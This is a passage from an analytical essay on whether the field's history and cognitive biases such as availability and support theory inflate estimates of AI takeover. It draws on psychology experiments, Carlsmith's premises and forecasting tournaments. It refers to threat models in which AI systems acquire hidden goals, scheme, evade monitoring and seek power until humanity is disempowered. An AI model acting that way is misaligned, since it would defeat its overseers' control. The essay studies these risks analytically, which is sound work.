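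Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who already knows a dispute well, including the best arguments on her own side, has no reason to suspect that a person presenting a new argument against her has left out a lot of evidence in her favour, so she has to deal with the argument itself. He thinks filtered evidence is most dangerous for people hearing about a question for the first time and from only one side.

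The reply works best for a reader who can check each premise and knows what the other side would say. It fails, or partly fails, in several situations common in debates about takeover.

Sometimes the evidence for a premise has itself been selected. Suppose a researcher supports the premise that AI systems acquire hidden goals by citing five experiments in which they did. Those five results are impressive if her colleagues ran eight experiments in total, but not if they ran 500 and wrote up only those five, even though every report is accurate. A reader who sees only the five reports can't tell which happened.

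Many arguments about takeover also don't prove their conclusion from their premises. They show how a takeover could happen, or why certain training methods would naturally lead to one. To get a probability from such an argument, the reader has to weigh it against whatever might prevent a takeover, and she can't weigh considerations that nobody has looked for. Checking each step would be enough for a proof, but an estimate of 10% can still be too high because of something the argument leaves out.

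Readers can also miss a flaw in an argument because few of them want to find one. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. A more balanced search for flaws might produce this kind of result. He still considered AI safety and governance high priorities.

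Finally, the field may have affected a researcher's ability to judge arguments. Vavova's volunteer can't reassure herself by looking at the data again, since priming would affect her second reading as much as her first. Similarly, if years among people who expect a takeover have made weak arguments look strong to the researcher, she can't correct for this by checking the premises herself. She would do better to ask capable people outside the field which premises they reject. But if the field only led her to read about takeover and not about coups, she has no special reason to distrust her judgment of what she read, and her arguments are no weaker.

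### What a one-sided search implies about the other dangers

If people have searched harder for arguments about takeover than about misuse and power concentration, the error may be in the estimates for the neglected dangers.

Suppose someone at first gave power concentration a 4% chance. She then read about AI risk for several years and came across few arguments for worrying about power concentration. She took this as a sign that there was little to worry about and lowered her estimate to 2%. That would be reasonable if many people had looked for such arguments and failed to find them. But if hardly anyone had looked, she would have come across few arguments whether or not there was much to worry about, so she should go back to 4%.

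If she makes the same correction for misuse, her estimates change from 10%, 2% and 2% to 10%, 4% and 4%. The critic was right that the field's history had distorted her view, but correcting the distortion has made her more worried about AI. The case is weaker for misuse, since people in biosecurity have been studying engineered pathogens all along and she may not have read their work.

Davidson did study AI-enabled coups at length, and his 10% estimate for them is some evidence that a search would raise the low figures. But he may have chosen the subject because he already thought coups likely, and his reasons for worrying about them have faced criticism for much less time than the arguments about takeover have. A critic who distrusts takeover researchers' estimates because of who chose to study takeover has to distrust his figure for the same reason.

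Kahane describes a similar choice in moral philosophy. The psychologist Joshua Greene asked readers to suppose that the suffering of faraway children fails to move us only because our ancestors had no dealings with distant people. Greene was uncomfortable concluding that we may therefore ignore those children. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we care about people nearby. Someone who wants to remove the arbitrary difference could help everyone or help no one, and the evolutionary explanation gives no reason to prefer helping everyone. Likewise, if a historical accident made people worry more about takeover than about coups, they could remove the difference by worrying less about takeover or more about coups. Choosing between these options requires evidence about AI and about the people who might misuse it.

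Kahane adds that anyone who debunks an opponent's belief should at least check that a similar influence didn't produce his own. A critic might give takeover a 0.1% probability because everyone in his profession finds the idea absurd and he has never had to examine it. His estimate would then be no more sensitive to the truth than the ones he attacks. If both sides' estimates are unreliable, it doesn't follow that the lower one is right.

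### Three readers

How far someone should lower her estimate of the probability of takeover after hearing the argument depends on what she based it on. The argument is strongest against someone like a journalist who has no time to study AI and has adopted the average estimate of people who work on takeover. If she took her figure from the staff in the earlier hiring example, and hiring explains the whole difference between them and everyone else, she should lower it from 9.3% to about 1.9%.

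The journalist won't know how much of the difference hiring explains, because the people who stay in a field also learn more about it. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* points out that the best-informed opinions tend to be the most affected by selection. In one survey of philosophers, 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. The specialists know the arguments about God better than other philosophers do, but many of them probably took up the subject because they already believed. Likewise, insiders' opinions about takeover reflect both more knowledge and a stronger selection effect than outsiders' opinions do. The journalist could give extra weight to people who studied takeover because somebody asked them to, such as forecasters in a tournament, since their prior opinions had less to do with their choice of subject.

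A second reader built her estimate from premises about how AI systems acquire goals, what they could do and whether people would stop them. She never used the field's attention as evidence, so steps 1 to 3 give her no reason to change the result. She should take the point about filtered arguments more seriously, because it applies to her premises. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases", where learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. He argues that learning this can still give a person a practical reason to investigate further. She might spend a month collecting the best arguments against her premises and asking people who left the field at which step of the argument they stopped believing it. If she finds nothing new, she can keep her 9% more confidently, because the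 search for arguments is now less one-sided. If she finds a serious objection, she should lower her estimate because of that objection.

The third reader is a funder with a fixed budget for reducing AI risk. He needs only the relative probabilities of the dangers, so steps 1 to 3 may be all he can use. Suppose he gave takeover 71% of the money because he took the field's attention to it as a sign that it was the most likely catastrophe. Once he accepts that the attention is no evidence of this, he has to find another basis for the split. If he settles on probabilities of 10% for takeover and 4% for each of the other two dangers, and all three are equally bad and equally easy to reduce, takeover should get 56% of the budget. He can make this correction without taking a side on steps 4 to 6. If he is also deciding whether to move money from malaria to AI risk, he needs an estimate of the absolute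 probabilities as much as the other two readers do.

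## Whether attention to a danger raises its judged probability

The critic still needs a reason to think that the field's history has raised its estimates of the probability of takeover. One psychological reason is that people may judge a danger more probable merely because they hear about it often or can picture it in detail. If so, a field that focused on takeover for accidental reasons would overestimate its probability, even if its members never treated one another's concern as evidence.

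### Causes of death and newspaper coverage

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can remember or imagine examples of it. They called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It often works because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when a rare event is memorable for another reason.

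In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for such errors in Americans' beliefs about 41 causes of death. They recruited 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. For each of 106 pairs of causes, participants chose the one more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year and estimated how many times more likely it was. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

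In a later experiment, 74 other people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. After allowing for that pattern, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people gave high figures for sensational deaths, such as those from tornadoes and floods, and low figures for undramatic ones, such as those from asthma and diabetes.

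The number people heard first also mattered. The group that started from 50,000 gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Its average estimate for botulism, which killed about two people a year, was 379, compared with 88 in the other group. A new researcher whose colleagues all say that takeover has a 10% chance may start from that figure in much the same way.

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979) then compared the judgments with coverage in two local newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides. People's estimates of the deaths from each cause had a correlation of about 0.7 with the number of deaths the papers reported, where 1 is a perfect correlation. After Combs and Slovic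 controlled for the true number of deaths, the correlations were 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other.

These figures don't show that newspapers caused the errors. Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers may also respond to what people already consider important. The same doubt applies to AI, since many people may have joined the field because they already thought takeover probable.

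Pachur's (2024) reanalysis, *The perception of dramatic risks*, weakened the case further. It combined the original American data with two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that measured people's judgments and media coverage for much the same causes of death. The media clearly gave dramatic deaths too much coverage across the three datasets, but people overestimated dramatic deaths compared with undramatic ones only in the American data. The combined results were about seven times as probable if drama made no difference to people's judgments as if it did. The number of deaths from a cause that people could recall among those they knew was a much better predictor of their estimates. Pachur suggests that people discount examples from the media because they know the media are a poor guide.

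There are two reasons to be careful about applying this reassuring result to takeover. First, Pachur compared rankings rather than numerical estimates. Someone who thinks that homicide, suicide and falls each kill ten times as many people as they do could still rank the three correctly. His method would detect a danger that had moved up the list, but could miss an error that raised every estimate on it, and a takeover estimate can be wrong in that way. Second, people judging the probability of takeover don't know anyone who died in one, so they have to use stories, arguments and other people's opinions.

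Availability can also make people underestimate dangers that have never materialised. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining floods worse than those they had experienced. But they also describe how scientists publicised the hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, and soon regretted it as increasingly frightening scenarios got more and more publicity. People who have never thought about takeover may therefore underestimate its probability, and people who discuss it every day may overestimate it.

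### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Experiments can separate cause from effect by randomly assigning what people think about. The first experiment in Carroll (1978), *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Students who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for their university's football team thought it more likely to be invited to a major end-of-season game than those who imagined a bad one. Neither exercise gave the students any information about the election or the team.

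Explaining an outcome has a similar effect. The psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman describe experiments in which people who explained how a hypothetical outcome might come about then thought it more likely than people who had not. One theory is that people have to assume temporarily that an outcome is true in order to explain it. While they assume this, they look for evidence that fits, interpret doubtful evidence in its favour and overlook the alternatives, and some of the extra confidence remains afterwards.

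This resembles the work of some takeover researchers. To write a scenario in which AI systems seize control, an author has to assume that they succeed and work out how. She might finish thinking takeover more likely than when she began, even if she found no new evidence. The same would be true of someone who writes scenarios about coups or engineered viruses, so the effect should raise the estimate for whichever danger people spend their time explaining.

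Hirt and Markman also found that people who explained two outcomes made less biased judgments than people who explained only one. The second outcome had to seem plausible but didn't have to be the opposite of the first. A researcher who has just written a takeover scenario might therefore get a more balanced estimate by also writing about how the head of an AI company could stage a coup, or how engineers could catch a scheming system in testing.

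### Causes left off a list

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to sort the ways something could go wrong into branches. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree for a car that won't start. Some people saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Others saw the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, such as vandalism. Everyone read that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility, and then estimated what percentage of starting failures belonged to each branch.

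People who saw the shorter tree should have added the percentages for the missing branches to "all other problems". The table gives the average answers that Slovic and colleagues report for college students and for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Cause of failure | Students, full tree | Students, short tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, short tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
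| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | not shown | 38.1% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |

With the short tree, the students should have given "all other problems" 46.8%, but gave it 14%. The mechanics should have given it 44.1%, but gave it 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omission as lay people. This description is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing percentage points to that category and the students only 16%. Expertise helped, but the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what the researchers had removed.

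Some of this could be sensible, since a person might assume that whoever drew the tree had named all the common causes and that anything missing must be rare. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested that explanation by varying how credible the story behind the tree was. They also tested whether people were unsure which causes belonged under which branch. Their results pointed to availability as a broad threat to such estimates, and ambiguous categories could add to the problem.

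So far the result concerns shares, since people were dividing up failures that had already happened. If takeover has its own branch and power concentration is part of "other", we should expect people to give takeover too large a share. The 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers had this weakness, because three of its five named scenarios were kinds of takeover.

But in a second study, people also judged how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason, and those who saw the full tree gave a higher probability than those who saw a shortened one. This is the closest these experiments come to the evidence the critic needs, because it suggests that a field which keeps listing new routes to takeover could raise its estimate of takeover's level as well as its share.

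The higher estimate may still be the more accurate one. *Facts vs. Fears* gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core-cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. An engineer who had not thought of a common cause would have considered the simultaneous failure of all five nearly impossible. Taking that possibility into account would have raised his estimate and made it more accurate. Similarly, someone who raises her estimate of takeover after reading about several routes to it may be exaggerating the probability now, or she may have overlooked something before.

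### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a mathematical account of such effects, called support theory, in 1994. It starts from the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description evokes some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person at the time. If s(A) is the support for description A and s(B) the support for description B, the judged probability that A rather than B is true is

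$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Describing A in more detail, particularly by listing different ways it could happen, tends to increase its support, s(A). "Death from natural causes" and "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" refer to the same deaths, but the second description usually receives more support.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a takeover estimate. Suppose a woman has only a vague idea of any AI danger. For her, "takeover" has a support of 4, "misuse or power concentration" also has 4, and "no takeover" has 96. She gives takeover a probability of 4/(4 + 96), or 4%, and its share of the two dangers' combined support is 4/(4 + 4), or 50%.

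She then reads detailed takeover scenarios that contain no new evidence, and the support for takeover rises to 10. The probability of takeover becomes 10/106, or 9.4%, and its share becomes 10/14, or 71%. The table also shows what happens if she goes on to read equally detailed scenarios about something else.

| What she has read about in detail | Support for takeover | Support for misuse or concentration | Support for no takeover | Takeover's level | Takeover's share |
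|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 96 | 4% | 50% |
| Takeover | 10 | 4 | 96 | 9.4% | 71% |
| Takeover and the other dangers | 10 | 10 | 102 | 8.9% | 50% |
| Takeover and ways it might not happen | 10 | 4 | 240 | 4% | 71% |

In the third row, misuse and power concentration get as much detail as takeover, and takeover's share returns to 50%. But its level hardly falls, because these two dangers are only a small part of the futures without a takeover. Describing them adds just 6 to the support for "no takeover".

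In the last row, she reads about how a takeover might fail to happen. AI progress could stall, training could give AI systems the right goals, monitoring could catch the systems that scheme, or rival AI systems could stop them. If this detail multiplies the support for "no takeover" by 2.5, as the takeover scenarios did for takeover, the level falls back to 4% while the share stays at 71%. Giving neglected dangers more attention can therefore correct the share without correcting the level. To correct the level, she has to consider futures in which things go well. People who work on preventing catastrophes have little reason to describe those futures.

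Adding detail can mean describing more routes to takeover or adding steps to a single story. A new route can make takeover more probable, because any one route would be enough. A new step can only make the story less probable, because every step has to happen. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the copies have to share a hidden goal, escape notice and come to do most of the economy's work. Readers may still find a story with many such steps more convincing than a bare statement that AI might take over. That would be a mistake, but judging takeover more probable after learning of a new route may not be.

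### Wording and format in surveys

The surveys of researchers run by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, may contain a mistake of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 edition, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The organisers gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about catastrophe. In each version, the outcome was human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species.

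| What causes the outcome | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes a narrower event than the first. Any catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, but the first version covers misuse as well. The second therefore can't be more probable, yet its median was twice as high.

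One explanation, from support theory, is that the words "human inability to control" remind people of a specific way for things to go wrong. The gap between the medians could also have arisen because different people answered the two versions, and because medians can jump when people favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The means differ much less. But the medians were also 5% and 10% in the 2022 edition, so the gap is probably not pure chance. Adding a time limit, which also narrows the event, lowered the mean slightly, as it should.

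Wording had a larger effect on the survey's forecasts of AI progress. Researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although occupations consist largely of tasks. The survey is three years old and much has happened in AI since, so neither the dates nor the catastrophe estimates are a guide to current opinion. But the differences between randomly assigned versions of a question still show how much phrasing can matter.

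The form in which people must answer can matter even more. In an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor reported in 1980, four groups judged how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated the number of deaths per 100,000 people with the condition, while another estimated how many people survive for each one who dies. Slovic and colleagues report the results on a common scale. For heart attacks, the first group's average was 13,011 deaths per 100,000, and the second group's was 131. The true figure was 16,250. For influenza, the four groups' averages ranged from 6 to 511, and the true figure was 1.

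The rankings were much more consistent across the groups. All four placed strokes, heart attacks and cancer among the four deadliest of the 13 conditions. People seem to have had a fairly stable idea of which conditions were more dangerous, but not of the numbers. If takeover estimates are similar, someone's view that takeover is likelier than misuse could deserve more trust than her estimate that takeover has a 10% chance of happening.

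### Researchers are not students with fault trees

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or other members of the public, who spent a few minutes on a question they had little reason to have considered before. Takeover researchers have thought about their question for years. That could protect them, since they already know many of the alternatives a student would overlook, and this may also be why the mechanics did better than the students. But the mechanics could also check their beliefs against the many cars they had seen fail to start, while takeover researchers have no such record. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the biases they found might be even stronger for hazards without adequate statistics, but they did not test this.

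Studying a danger closely also differs from imagining it, because close study can turn up reasons to think the danger less likely. A student who imagines Carter winning doesn't have to find out whether he can carry Ohio, but a researcher who works on a takeover scenario for a year has to ask how the AI systems would pay for computers, coordinate with one another and hide what they were doing from the people who monitor them. At each step she may find an obstacle she had not known about and lower her estimate. The experiments on imagination are weak evidence about such cases, because they gave people no opportunity to discover that they were wrong.

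Knowing about availability bias is probably not enough to avoid it. In one experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues showed people 19 pairs of causes of death that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked them to do better. They explained to 29 of the participants how publicity and memorable cases distort these judgments, and gave examples. The other 27 got no explanation. On average, 53.8% of the answers from people who got the explanation improved on the earlier ones, compared with 52.4% from those who didn't. A researcher who reads about the bias and resolves not to be misled by it may also do no better.

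Changing the task seems more promising. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention one study in which people gave less biased estimates after working hard to think of specific examples of each class of events, and another in which people gave better estimates after splitting a question into smaller ones they knew more about. Both methods would suit a takeover researcher, provided she also listed ways a takeover could fail.

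### How large the distortion could be

The fault-tree results allow a rough guess at the size of the effect. With the full tree, students attributed 53% of failures to the battery, fuel system and engine combined and 47% to everything else, or odds of about 1.1 to 1. With the short tree, the odds were about 6.1 to 1, so leaving out the other branches multiplied them by about 5. For the mechanics, the odds rose from about 1.3 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1, a factor of about 3. The different medians in the AI Impacts survey correspond to a factor of about 2.

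If attention had inflated someone's odds of takeover by the same factors, an estimate of 10% should come down as follows:

| Source of the factor | Factor | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts wording, medians | 2 | about 5% |
| Fault tree, mechanics | 3 | about 4% |
| Fault tree, students | 5 | about 2% |

These corrections are large enough to change some decisions. But lowering an estimate from 10% to 0.1% means dividing the odds by about 111, and no effect of omission or detail described here comes close to that. The effects of answer format do, but they can push an estimate in either direction, so a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% is as exposed to them as a researcher's estimate of 10%.

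The factors also apply only loosely to takeover. The short tree left out some causes, whereas everyone who works on takeover knows that it might not happen, so a factor of 3 or 5 may be too high. But people looked at the tree only briefly, while researchers spend years on takeover, so the factors could also be too low. Participants in the imagination experiments usually give their judgments soon after the exercise, so the results do not show whether the effect builds up over a career or wears off in a day.

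A reader also risks correcting for the same thing twice. Suppose reading the arguments multiplied her odds of takeover by 5, raising her probability from 2% to 9%. If any detailed account of a takeover would have doubled her odds, regardless of the quality of its arguments, then the arguments themselves contributed only a factor of 2.5, and her probability should be about 5%. But if she had already reduced the factor from 5 to 3 because the search for arguments was one-sided, she may have allowed for part of this effect, since that search is one reason the takeover scenarios are so detailed and the alternatives so vague.

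To measure the effect directly, researchers could ask people with technical knowledge of AI to estimate all three dangers, then randomly assign them to spend several weeks studying takeover, coups or how AI development could go well. If estimates of takeover rose in the group that studied it and were still higher six months later, attention would be the cause. To find out whether the rise was a mistake, the researchers would also have to ask what each person had learned.

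## What published takeover estimates rest on

When someone publishes only a probability of takeover, such as 10%, a critic can't tell whether the field's history influenced it. A few people have also published their reasoning, so we can check whether any step depends on the choice to focus on takeover rather than misuse or power concentration.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a well-known estimate of takeover risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would involve. He called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and split the risk of their disempowering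 humanity by 2070 into six premises, giving each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
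5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx5\%$$

None of Carlsmith's six premises compares takeover with misuse or power concentration. Premise 3 does make a comparison, but between two kinds of AI system. Carlsmith also left out scenarios in which AI gives the wrong people power. He could keep all six probabilities even if a historian proved that researchers had focused on takeover rather than misuse only because Bostrom wrote about takeover.

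Misuse could still affect the calculation indirectly. An anonymous reviewer of the report objected that it neglected connections between the two dangers. For example, a disaster caused by misuse might frighten governments into controlling AI more strictly, which would make premises 4 and 5 less likely. Carlsmith also lists helping dictators or terrorists among the ways a misaligned system could gain influence, so someone who has studied coups may know something relevant to premise 5. But these are reasons to revise particular premises, and a critic would have to argue for them separately.

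### How a general bias could affect the result

The field's history could also have affected the estimate by making every premise look more plausible than it is. Carlsmith wrote that the people he talked to most about these issues were "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them", and he expected this to affect his thinking in ways unrelated to the truth. He tried to adjust his numbers for it, but only roughly.

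Because the estimate multiplies six numbers, a small bias in each produces a large bias in the result. If every premise were overstated by a tenth, the product would be too high by a factor of 1.1⁶, or about 1.77, and the correct figure would be 2.9% instead of 5.1%. For the correct figure to be 0.1%, every premise would have to be nearly twice as high as it should be. The correct value would then be 21% instead of 40% for premise 3, and 49% instead of 95% for premise 6.

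The method can also make an estimate too low. Carlsmith noted that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise lowers the total. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises are false, for instance if someone deployed a dangerous system that didn't look attractive. If each of the first five probabilities is raised by a tenth of its value and the last is raised to 100%, the result is 8.7%.

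To check for such effects, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave only the new total. Expecting AI sooner can't account for the whole increase, because raising the probability of premise 1 to 100% and leaving the others alone gives only 7.9%. He must have raised the probability of at least one later premise or given more weight to routes that the six premises don't cover.

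AI has advanced so much since 2021 that 65% now looks low for premise 1. A reader who treats premise 1 as nearly certain and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers would get a takeover probability of about 8%. This revision doesn't depend on why anyone chose to study takeover.

### Disagreement among people with the same background

People who learned from the same books and worked in the same circles give very different estimates of the chance of AI takeover, so the field's history does not determine its members' estimates. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, gave misaligned AI takeover a 3% chance this century. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave it 35% in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022).

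Both estimates cover the same event and period, so differences in the question can't explain the gap. The gap comes partly from a disagreement about when AI would transform the economy. Lifland calculated that MacAskill gave this about a 33% chance by 2100, while Lifland gave it 80%. Dividing each person's takeover estimate by his figure for transformation gives the chance of takeover if AI does transform the economy, which is about 9% for MacAskill and 44% for Lifland. Their estimates therefore differed by a factor of 2.4 on timing and nearly 5 on the chance of takeover afterwards.

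The reviewers of Carlsmith's report used his premises and his deadline of 2070, so their estimates are more directly comparable. The table compares his numbers with those of Lifland, fellow AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and Ben Garfinkel, the researcher from Bostrom's institute who had lost confidence in the central argument of *Superintelligence*.

| Premise | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
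|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 30% | 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 15% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| 4. Very damaging power-seeking | 50% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 30% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 0.4% | 5% | 30% | 44% |
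| Overall estimate | 0.4% | 5% | 30% | 65% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is higher than the product of his estimates for each stage because he suspected that splitting an argument into stages makes its conclusion look less likely than it is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, put the risk above 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%.

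Garfinkel estimated 0.4% and Lifland 30%, which differ by a factor of about 74. The largest part of the gap comes from premise 3, on which they differ fivefold. Both know the standard arguments for takeover, so exposure to those arguments can't explain the gap. Garfinkel, who gave the lowest estimate in the table, had even worked at Bostrom's institute.

A shared history could still have raised everyone's estimates. For example, three people might have put the probability of takeover at 1%, 4% and 15% if they had never joined the field. If joining tripled each person's odds, their estimates would now be about 3%, 11% and 35%. They would disagree about as widely as before, and all three estimates would be too high. The spread shows only that the shared history doesn't determine anyone's exact estimate. To find out whether it moved the average, we need to compare people inside the field with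 people outside it.

People inside the field still disagree about as much. In a February 2026 survey of people attending a summit on existential risk, the 59 respondents' estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and respondents understood "disempowerment" in different ways. People who think the danger is tiny are unlikely to attend such a summit, so the survey provides little evidence of how many of them there are.

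### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute compared insiders with outsiders in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where AI experts put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they exchanged arguments and could revise their answers. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive written reasons. Because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, the organisers also rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's answers about distant dates.

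The median superforecaster put the probability of a disaster in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

The tournament also asked participants how they would allocate money and researchers to reduce catastrophic risks. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe on this scale by 2100. Yet Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 extra researchers. When they had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending on these risks, they gave the largest share to nuclear weapons in their final answers. They probably favored AI for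 the extra resources because they considered it neglected, even though they thought its risk was very low.

Different expectations about the pace of AI explain little of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median therefore fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

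In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people over eight weeks, as described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven "concerned" experts started with a median of 25% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 20%. Eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, started at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

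One result supports the critic's claim that estimates depend on social influences. Participants in both groups would have found it especially informative to learn that their peers had changed their minds about AI risk. If the concerned experts rely on one another in this way, the field's history could have affected their estimates by shaping whom they consider their peers. But the sceptics rely on one another too, so the same objection applies to their estimate of 0.12%.

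### Who has the better record

A takeover researcher might prefer her own side's estimate if the sceptics had a worse record of forecasting AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares results on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%.

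This is the independent evidence she was looking for, but she can conclude little from it. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with how much long-run risk a person saw. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly may be wrong about when dangerous AI would arrive but right about whether it would seek power.

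The experts' estimates may also partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted in a comment on the tournament's announcement. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If experts with low estimates were more likely to leave, those who stayed would give higher estimates than experts in general.

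Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants failed to converge because they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. They could have made this mistake because they mostly meet people who are equally worried. But people often assume that others share their opinions, so the finding doesn't prove that the field is isolated.

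### Knowledge, persuasion or self-selection

People who know more about AI safety ideas tend to be more worried. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe.) Respondents rated their familiarity with ideas such as "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain power and protect themselves. They also said how much they agreed with statements about AI.

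The least worried people were the least familiar with the ideas. For example, 41% of those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it well. Field suggests scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting its premises.

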